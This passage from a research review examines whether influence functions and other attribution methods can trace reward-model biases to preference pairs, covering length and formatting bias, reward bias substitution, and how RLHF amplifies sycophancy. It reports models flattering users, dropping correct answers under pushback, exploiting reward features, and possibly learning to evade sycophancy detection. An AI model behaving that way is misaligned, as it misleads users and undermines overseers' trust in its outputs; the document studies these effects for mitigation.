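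Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the procedures for validating influence functions may cause some of the apparent fragility. The more influential reply, from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, was that influence functions are accurate about something other than retraining. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

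1. Retraining may start from scratch, while the influence function describes a small move away from the finished model.
2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving the parameters.
3. Training usually stops before the minimum, so retraining also changes the model simply by training it further.
4. The formula is linear, and the true response is not.
5. The solver for the inverse Hessian is inexact.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every network that Bae and colleagues tried. The last two, which are the actual errors of calculation, were usually at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the proximal Bregman response function, which builds in the first three parts and penalizes moving away from the finished model's parameters and outputs. According to Grosse and colleagues, the formula approximates this narrower quantity in large language models.

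They removed one random training image at a time, 20 times per network, and compared the influence estimate of the change in test loss with the change measured in three ways. The table gives rank correlations for a handwritten-digit task.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
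| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These correlations are rough because there were only 20 removals per network, but those in the first column are all close to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the proximal Bregman response as a way of giving influence functions realistic assumptions. Agreement with that response shows that a method does its calculation well, but it doesn't show that retraining would give the same result.

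Bae and colleagues argue that exact retraining is unnecessary for jobs such as finding mislabeled examples. That is reasonable, since a person can check a flagged pair by reading it. The argument is weaker for claims that a pair caused a trait, because those are claims about the model the developers would have trained without the pair. The result of retraining may be somewhat easier to predict for DPO than for training from random parameters, since every DPO rerun starts from the same SFT checkpoint. But DPO stops early, and early stopping was the largest source of mismatch in the one small language model that Bae and colleagues tested.

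In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported mostly negative results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then measured how often the training example each method rated most influential for a harmful reply was itself harmful. Random guessing would pick a harmful example 8% of the time. DataInf did so 7.3% of the time, LiSSA 0.3%, and a plain comparison of gradients 0.1%. Comparing the model's activations on the training example and the reply did so 97.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone left the model safe, so the harmful examples were the cause.

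The results are serious, but two of the explanations for them are weak. The first is that an adapter's Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, so with damping its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature has little effect. That approximation holds in directions without curvature, but those hardly matter, because each training example adds curvature along its own gradient. With a damping of 0.1, the inverse in a direction of curvature 1 is 0.91, whereas the identity approximation gives 10. The experiments only partly support the explanation. LiSSA's results were close to those of the plain gradient comparison, but DataInf's sometimes differed widely (39% against 14% on a task of transforming sentences).

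Another explanation is that parameter changes don't track behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data both moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the target gradient, so two changes of equal length in different directions can have very different scores.

### Noise between training runs

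Even a perfect attribution method can't predict the chance differences between training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits a prediction's expected squared error into two terms. The first is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome over many runs. The second is the variance of the outcome from run to run, which is the same for every method.

For a single pair, the second term usually dominates. Suppose deleting a pair shortens greetings by half a word on average, and greeting length varies between runs with a standard deviation of two words. Measuring that effect with a standard error of a quarter of a word would take 128 runs with the pair and 128 without it. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a large image dataset, even their retraining results were too noisy to serve as a reliable standard.

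MAGIC removes the noise by fixing the random seed and the order of the data. It then works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how the final outcome changes with each example's weight. When the researchers dropped random 1% subsets of the instruction data for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. On an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions become less accurate when 20% of the data is dropped, which matters here because retraining tests on preference data remove 8% or more.

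This is the strongest result so far for predicting the effect of removing data, and the method looks well suited to traits because one backward pass gives the influence of every training example on a single number, such as the average loss over a target set. However, the training run has to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the weights of examples lead to small, regular changes in the outcome. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard recipes are not smooth, though a modified version often is. An auditor of a finished model would need to repeat its training with a smooth recipe, and the scores would describe the repeated run. MAGIC's scores also apply to only one seed. A developer deciding whether to delete pairs before training the next model needs the average over seeds, which means repeating the calculation for several seeds.

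Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go further and try to predict how data changes the whole spread of outcomes across training runs. Suppose a model trained on all the pairs gives in to a user's pushback about 20% of the time in every run. Without a certain group of pairs, half of the runs give in 5% of the time and the other half 35%. The average is still 20%, so a score based on averages would rate the group as irrelevant, even though it made the outcome much more predictable. The paper also derives influence functions from its framework without assuming convexity, which partly answers the objection that the formula has no justification for neural networks.

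### Adding up scores for a group

Nearly every method in use predicts the effect of a group by adding the scores of its examples, and the linear datamodeling score relies on the same assumption. The sum can be wrong when examples teach the same thing. If two pairs teach the same habit, deleting only one may change nothing because the other still teaches it. Both pairs then get scores near zero, which add up to almost nothing, yet deleting both would remove the habit. In the eight-pair example from the influence calculation, the estimate for removing a group was off by about 8% even though the model had a single parameter. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, and that the gap between retraining from scratch and continuing from the finished model also grew.

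*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pre-training case in which removing groups of documents worked poorly. Zachary Coalson and colleagues had used EK-FAC scores to trace toxic text in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents cut it by 33% but noticeably reduced the model's fluency.

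Part of the problem was that each score covered a whole document, so it combined the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and stray unusual tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens instead and suppressed about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level with little loss of fluency. Preference pairs have the same problem on a smaller scale. A 300-word response may contain one flattering sentence, and the pair's gradient combines the effect of that sentence with the effects of every other difference between the two responses.

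### Similar text and large gradients

Examples that merely resemble the target can also score high. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, partly to test for this. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method found them. They confirmed that adding the unsafe examples made models less safe. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe responses to dangerous requests, such as refusals. Accuracy dropped substantially, because the methods had partly been detecting dangerous topics rather than unsafe responses.

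Preference data always resembles the harder version. Two pairs can have the same prompt and the same two responses and differ only in the label, so that one rewards complying with a harmful request and the other rewards refusing it. A search for similar text would return both, so a method has to use the label to tell them apart, as influence scores do through the sign of d.

Jiao and colleagues found that no method performed best on every task, and that simpler tools, such as a language model used as a classifier, matched or beat attribution on some of them. They also criticize earlier tests that trace facts to training documents for favoring methods that detect shared wording.

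Activation comparisons did badly when Park and colleagues tested whether scores predict the outcome of retraining on random subsets, but they easily beat influence functions in tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues. Most of those tests measured whether a method found training examples of the same kind as the test example, and finding similar examples is what an activation comparison does. Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected. The activation comparison did better on two of three tasks, and the methods were about equal on the third, simple arithmetic. Similarity can therefore be good enough for choosing useful data, even if it doesn't predict the size of an effect.

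Gradient size causes the opposite error, giving unrelated examples high scores. For a reply about insider trading, DataInf ranked an explanation of how to recycle paper as the most influential example, and two other gradient methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. This may have happened because an example with a very large gradient can rank near the top for almost any target. In DPO, long responses get large gradients, so an auditor should check whether the same pairs rank highest for several unrelated traits.

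### Pruning the summarization data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's July 2025 summarization study is the most direct retraining test of influence functions on a reward model. They used pairs from TL;DR, a public dataset of human choices between two summaries, keeping only those with at least one summary of 24 tokens or fewer. They removed the worst-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model from its original checkpoint with the same settings. They compared the results with those from removing random pairs and from removing pairs selected by gradient similarity, which is the influence score without the Hessian.

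Removing the worst 10% gave the largest gain of any share tested, 1.5%, but the best of several results tends to overstate the true gain. With 15% removed, the reward model did about as well as with the full data. On the test set of 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about three points either way, not counting variation between training runs.

Removing helpful pairs had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to chance after removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, but was about 56% after removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful. Influence functions did better only at finding harmful pairs.

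Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for harmful pairs, which contradict the rest of the data, but not for helpful ones, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity. If so, the two methods should have agreed on which pairs were most helpful. Instead, they agreed there only about as often as expected by chance, and agreed strongly on which pairs were most harmful. They therefore probably removed many of the same harmful pairs, so the difference in accuracy between them may be noise. The study shows that scores can find pairs a reward model depends on, but not that influence functions find harmful pairs better than a method that needs less compute.

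### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

In a November 2026 position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better choices of data than methods that normally need fewer resources, when both get the same total. That total includes the computing and human reading needed to find out what to change. The baselines can use the equivalent resources for more training or for trying more settings. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if attribution doesn't lead to better choices under those terms.

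The argument is about pre-training data and comes without new experiments, but it applies at least as well to preference pairs. A fair comparison in the OLMo 2 study would require spending as much money on the language-model judge as on finding prompts for the activation probe, for instance by grading each pair several times with a better rubric.

One objection is that attribution has purposes other than choosing data. A developer may want to know why a model flatters its users even if a classifier that needs little compute would clean the data just as well. Matlin and colleagues accept this and separate three questions: which data contributed to a past model, whether an explanation is right, and whether a change to the data helps. Evidence on one doesn't settle the others, so a successful deletion doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it, since deleting pairs for the wrong reason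 can still work.

### A minimum fair test

A study that claims to have found the pairs behind a trait needs a baseline of equally many random pairs, treated the same way. If it relabels 30,000 flagged pairs, it should also relabel 30,000 random ones, because relabeling random pairs removed over a third of the harmful behavior in the OLMo 2 study. When the flagged pairs are unusually long, the random ones should match them in length.

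Each arm needs several training runs because results vary from run to run. In the OLMo 2 study, the rate of harmful responses after removing random pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, though that estimate comes from only three runs. With that much noise, it takes about six runs per method to detect a one-point difference between two methods. Matlin and colleagues set a minimum of three runs in their example protocol, which is enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 points.

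The study should also include a baseline that doesn't use attribution. For length bias, it could flag pairs in which the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one. For sycophancy, a language model could judge whether the chosen response in each pair gives in to a mistaken user. An attribution method that can't beat these baselines may still be interesting, but it isn't needed for cleaning a dataset.

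Researchers need to measure side effects on prompts outside the target set. A model trained to write less may leave out necessary steps, and one trained to agree less may contradict users who are right. General abilities such as math and instruction following can also decline. Matlin and colleagues recommend setting the acceptable losses in advance, for example half a point of accuracy on unrelated tests, so that nobody can excuse a decline after seeing the results.

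Xiao and Aranguri came closest to this standard. They used random baselines and a language-model judge and tested for side effects, but they ran each treatment only once. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had a random baseline but no length rule or language-model judge, and they measured only accuracy. A full test would compare unmodified data, flagged pairs, random pairs and one simple rule, with six seeds for each. That would take 24 DPO runs, or about ten days on one machine at ten hours a run.

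## Does correcting flagged comparisons reduce length bias?

Nobody seems to have run such a test for length bias. Min and colleagues came closest, choosing pairs to relabel by influence score, but their reward models for length ranked held-out pairs less accurately than chance. In the other relevant studies, researchers picked pairs by a simple rule, wrote new pairs, or left the data alone and changed how the reward model learns. These studies don't test attribution, but they show what correcting the data can achieve when the pairs are easy to find.

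### How often the longer response wins

Chosen responses in public preference data are longer on average than rejected ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted the words in four datasets for *From Lists to Emojis*.

| Collection | Who chose | Words in chosen response | Words in rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, a mixture of public datasets | Mixed | 167 | 140 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 192 | 160 |
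| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 |

The longer response wins more often than it loses, but not by a large margin. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that it won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of human-labeled answers to open questions; 59.6% in Stack, which ranks answers on technical forums by upvotes; and 63.1% in RLCD, a synthetic dialogue dataset. *RRM* (2024) reported about 60% for its own reward-model data.

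These modest majorities had large effects. A reward model trained on WebGPT scored eight responses to each prompt, and the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Reinforcement learning with PPO then lengthened the average response from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after PPO and found that only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from anything other than length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

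They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of simulated comparisons, almost as often as the model trained with the real reward model (58%). In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Wei Shen and colleagues also found that reward correlated strongly with length when a reward model trained on Anthropic's data scored 4,000 responses.

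None of this tells us how many of the longer responses deserved to win, which matters a great deal for any correction.

### When a few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues planted a formatting bias to see how little data it takes to create one. From 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, they deleted every pair containing the format they were testing, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the two responses were the same except that the chosen one had the format. After training reward models based on Llama 3 8B, they measured how often each model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would prefer it about 50% of the time.

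| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

With 200 test pairs, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the first two figures for bold text are hard to tell apart. The increase for lists is clear even at 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs.

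Such a small number of pairs can do this because the two responses in each pair differ only in formatting, so formatting is all the model can learn from them. The rest of the data contains no formatted responses, so no other pair counteracts this effect.

This is the most favorable case for attribution. The cause is a few hundred pairs whose gradients should point in nearly the same direction, and deleting them removes less than 1% of the data. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether an attribution method could find them. Length bias is a much harder case because almost every pair contains a longer and a shorter response, and so pushes the model toward longer or shorter responses.

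The formatting bias grew during later training. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote responses, the reward models ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the ranked pairs. The model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training with any of the reward models, including the one without planted pairs. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used less of this formatting and alternated between generating responses and training on them. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single DPO run on 60,000, and further rounds added more. PPO also produced more bias than the single DPO run.

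Removing the natural formatting bias required deleting far more data than removing a planted one would. A reward model trained on the original pairs preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Deleting every pair that contained either format lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, but removed 57% of the data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat prompts and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. Zhang and colleagues didn't delete the same number of random pairs for comparison, so the drop in accuracy might come from having less data or from losing pairs in which a list made the answer better.

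### What happens when the data is balanced

Singhal and colleagues tried a similar rule for length. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they deleted random pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation of reward with length, all pairs | Correlation, balanced |
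|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing eliminated the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by seven to nine points on all three. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and PPO failed to raise its reward. The best result was on Stack, where the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and a simulated judge preferred it to the model trained on all pairs 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may have other features that are easy to learn once length is no longer useful.

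On RLCD, the reward model still favored length after the counts were equal. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's reward margin over several epochs. Most margins stayed near zero. The longer response was more likely to have won in pairs with higher average margins, and the shorter response had won most of the pairs with strongly negative margins. The reward models may have relied on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response had won.

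They then trained new reward models on the roughly half of the data where predictions were least confident. This method selects pairs by their training history, so it is closer to attribution than balancing is, although it didn't target length directly. The correlation with length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets, by more than ten points on Stack.

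Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT with a different base model, Vicuna-7B. They measured the reward model's errors separately on pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when longer won | Errors when shorter won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
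| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ALBM, their own method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing reduced errors by 27 points on one group and raised them by 25 on the other. The group that got worse is larger, so overall accuracy fell.

Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer response won, whether or not the question needed a long answer. The category can therefore include pairs in which an annotator wrongly rewarded padding, so some of the extra errors may be cases in which the balanced model was right to disagree with the label.

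They also trained language models with each reward model. Responses averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward model and 125 with the balanced one, compared with 198 for the SFT model. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary version in 45% of comparisons and the balanced version in 25%. GPT-4o tends to favor longer responses, so the gap probably overstates the loss in quality.

### Why balancing goes too far

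Length partly tracks quality, so balancing deletes labels that reward useful detail along with labels that reward padding.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and the longer response is really better in 550 of them, but annotators who like long answers choose it in 600. As in the eight-pair example, a reward model whose only input is length learns a weight of ln(600/400) = 0.41. The correct weight is ln(550/450) = 0.20. Balancing deletes 200 pairs in which the longer response won and brings the weight to zero, about as far below the correct weight as 0.41 is above it.

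Deleting 111 of those pairs, or relabeling 50, would give the correct weight. But calculating these numbers requires knowing the true share, 55%, and the labels only show 60%. Influence scores can estimate how far each deletion moves the weight, but they don't supply the true share either, so the auditor has to decide when to stop.

ALBM gives the reward model separate scores for quality and length, and trains a third component to set how much of the length score to add for each prompt. Language models trained with it beat those trained with the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%. Its small accuracy advantage over the ordinary reward model didn't carry over to two other base models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B, though ALBM did better than balancing on both.

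### Writing new pairs instead of deleting old ones

Developers can also keep the original data and add pairs that contradict the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests this for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to amplify one trait while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For 100 queries per trait, three people chose between the two versions. The miscalibration rate is how often a reward model disagreed with the majority.

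All four reward models in the study trained on the same public collection, in which annotators only mildly favored the traits. When only one of the two responses had the trait, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time for list formatting and 54.4% of the time for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

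To correct this, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither response showed the trait. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it, then paired the rewrite with the original chosen response and labeled the original as preferred. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

| Trait | Change in miscalibration, in points |
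|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people preferred the amplified trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed. Results got worse for sycophancy and list formatting because the reward models already favored them no more than people did, and penalizing them overcorrected.

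The gain for length is small, only three or four queries in 100. One reason may be that the rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o padded it, so a reward model may rank the new pair correctly for reasons unrelated to length. Training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes the model little. Pairs of responses with the same content but different lengths would isolate length better.

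In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 RLHFlow pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer. To create new pairs, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses, either changing the length while keeping the content or degrading the content while keeping the length.

Kim and colleagues used the first kind of rewrite to find biased pairs. Suppose a reference reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a short one, B. If it switches to B once A is cut to B's length without losing content, its preference probably depended on the extra words. The researchers flagged a pair when more than half of its rewrites reversed the model's choice, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). They then added 412,286 new pairs to the training data. These were the reversed comparisons, labeled with the new preference, and pairs that favored an original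 response over its degraded version.

Further training on these pairs raised a reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which users had preferred a clearly shorter response. A language model trained with the corrected reward model wrote responses 45% shorter than those of a model trained with the original. Its raw win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was also higher, at 32.6% instead of 28.5%, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2% instead of 19.0%.

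These are the best results for a length correction applied to the data, but the reward models behind them were weak. Accuracy on RewardBench was 48.6% before the correction and 50.6% after it, both about chance. A reward model that scores 49.3% on the Chatbot Arena comparisons has stopped favoring length without learning to recognize the better short answer. It is hard to see why such a model would train a better chatbot, and a test with a stronger reward model would help settle whether the gain is real. The new labels also depend on the reference model's judgment once the lengths match, so a poor reference model adds noise.

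Changing the loss removes the need to choose pairs. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, criticize earlier corrections for assuming that reward rises linearly with length. Their method learns the shape of the relationship and corrects for it. Its accuracy was more even between pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one did, and the resulting language models had higher length-controlled win rates than the baselines. Zhang and colleagues also had success changing the loss. Their reward model had a second score that absorbed the effect of formatting, and it preferred bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, with almost no drop in performance on RewardBench.

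Only Min and colleagues used per-pair attribution in the sense of estimating what training on each pair did to the model.

| Study | How it chose the pairs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Influence scores | Relabeled them |
| Singhal and colleagues | Difference in length; separately, training history | Deleted them |
| Bu and colleagues | Difference in length | Deleted them |
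| Zhang and colleagues | Any bold text or list | Deleted them |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Trait absent from both responses | Added rewritten versions |
| Kim and colleagues | Choice reversed after a change in length | Added rewritten versions |

Kim and colleagues' test examines pairs one at a time, but it measures how a reward model scores a pair, not whether that pair taught the model to favor length. They also didn't try adding rewrites of the pairs their test had cleared, so it isn't clear that flagging helped.

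### When the pressure moves to another trait

A correction can reduce length bias and still leave the language model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) argues that suppressing one feature of a reward often makes training exploit another feature correlated with it.

The theory treats a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as length and how confident a response sounds, plus a remainder. A correction for length estimates the weight on length using a fixed set of test responses, then subtracts the length term from the reward. By construction, the corrected reward no longer depends on length on the test set. But the language model then trains on responses it writes itself, which can have a different mix of features.

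A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reward gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, both features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's responses, and β is 1. The best possible policy then shifts each feature's average by its own weight plus the other feature's weight times their correlation.

| Starting model's longer responses | Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
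|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge more (correlation −0.5) | Original | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hedge more (correlation −0.5) | Length removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Sound surer (correlation +0.5) | Original | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Sound surer (correlation +0.5) | Length removed | +0.5 | +1.0 |

With the first starting model, the correction doubles the increase in confidence, even though the weight on confidence is unchanged, because training no longer favors the long, hedged responses that had been holding confidence down. With the second starting model, the same correction reduces the increase in confidence. The reward models are identical in both cases, so they would get the same scores on any fixed test set.

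The paper proves a general version of this. It constructs four starting models. The same correction succeeds on the first, succeeds on the second but strengthens another unwanted feature, replaces one bias with another on the third, and only lowers quality on the fourth. No measure computed only on the fixed test data can tell the four cases apart, even one that uses the true quality of every response. Researchers can tell them apart by comparing the language models trained before and after the correction, as long as they measure quality and every other feature they are concerned about, since an unmeasured feature can still get worse.

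In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a recent reward model. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens from the reward, and ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. Going from no penalty to the strongest one shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and confidence predicted correctness less well. With no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

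It is less certain that the language model got worse because it became overconfident. The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point drop in accuracy, and shorter answers may be less accurate because the model has less room to work out a fact before stating it. In either case, anyone checking only response length would have called the correction a success.

The researchers also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Pooled across prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, though, the four strongest reward models then favored shorter responses, and three of them did so more strongly than they had originally favored longer ones. The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. Twelve showed that the trained language model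 improved but didn't report enough about other traits to rule out substitution, and none reported everything needed to confirm a clean success.

All of these corrections changed the reward, not the data. But the paper defines a correction as any change that makes the reward depend less on one feature, which would include retraining a reward model without the pairs flagged for length. Deleting pairs may even be riskier than adding a penalty, because a flagged pair can also teach the reward model to value hedging, worked steps or sources. Some evidence suggests that corrections through data can strengthen a different bias. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had trained it further on data meant to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

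An auditor who deletes pairs flagged for length therefore needs to check the language model as well as the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends a check called best-of-N, which takes relatively little compute. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks one. Researchers can compare the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the picks before and after the correction, using at least two different starting models.

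Sycophancy belongs on that list because it can be tied to length. The researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer of every post to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt. A reward model that learns to prefer brevity could therefore favor flattery, although the length penalty in the GRPO experiment didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

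## Does correcting flagged comparisons reduce sycophancy?

In the tests so far, removing flagged preference pairs has barely reduced sycophancy in a language model. Swapping the labels on every pair has reduced it, and so has changing which models write the responses.

### Why preference data came under suspicion

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy across commercial chatbots. In human preference comparisons, a response that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to win, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses.

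OpenAI later gave a similar explanation for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in spring 2025 because the model, then the main one in ChatGPT, had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward signal. Each of these ratings applies to one response rather than comparing two, and OpenAI didn't trace the flattery to particular ratings, so its account is evidence about a source of feedback, not about individual examples.

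### How a small labeling bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased labels make a tuned model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and suppose the SFT model agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user. As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible policy under a reward r and a penalty β multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Let a be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies and c the average over the correcting ones. The probability of agreeing becomes

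p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × c)

This is larger than p exactly when a is larger than c. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty, so they write exp(βr). When the penalty β is large and training changes the model only slightly, the condition simplifies to the agreeing replies having a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

The gap in average reward comes from the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers exactly, the gap equals

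B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, where P is the probability that a labeler prefers the agreeing one.

Suppose the SFT model agrees with false claims 10% of the time, and labelers prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. After training, the model agrees 12% of the time if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.1, and 86% if β is 0.05. If the SFT model never agrees with false claims, training does not increase agreement.

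Labelers can also prefer agreement on average without causing amplification. Suppose they pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09 because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preference for it in the other nine.

To see how often real reward models meet the condition, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so they favored correction on most prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-N selection on an SFT model's replies.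 Selecting from more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others, which supports the theory's prediction of when sycophancy rises or falls.

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that changes the reward without changing the pairs. On prompts with a false premise, developers subtract β × log(a/c) from the reward of every agreeing reply whenever a is larger than c. In the example above, the subtraction is 0.20, which keeps the model at 10%. They prove that this is the smallest change that prevents sycophancy from rising, but they didn't train a model with it. The remedy also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model in training might learn to evade detection.

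### The trait more than doubles during DPO

On this theory, an auditor should look at comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply, since only those can favor one group over the other. Blank and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 7B. Its developers trained it with SFT, then DPO on the Dolci pairs, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

To measure sycophantic agreement, Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. They then pushed back with 11 different messages, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicts the answer. None of the messages named another option. The model changed its correct answer to a wrong one 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% at the end of training. The rate depended heavily on the wording, and at the DPO checkpoint it was 0% for one message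 and 92% for another.

Almost nothing in the Dolci data resembles this test. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange with the user. A keyword search followed by a language-model check found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, and none of their chosen responses abandons a right answer under pressure.

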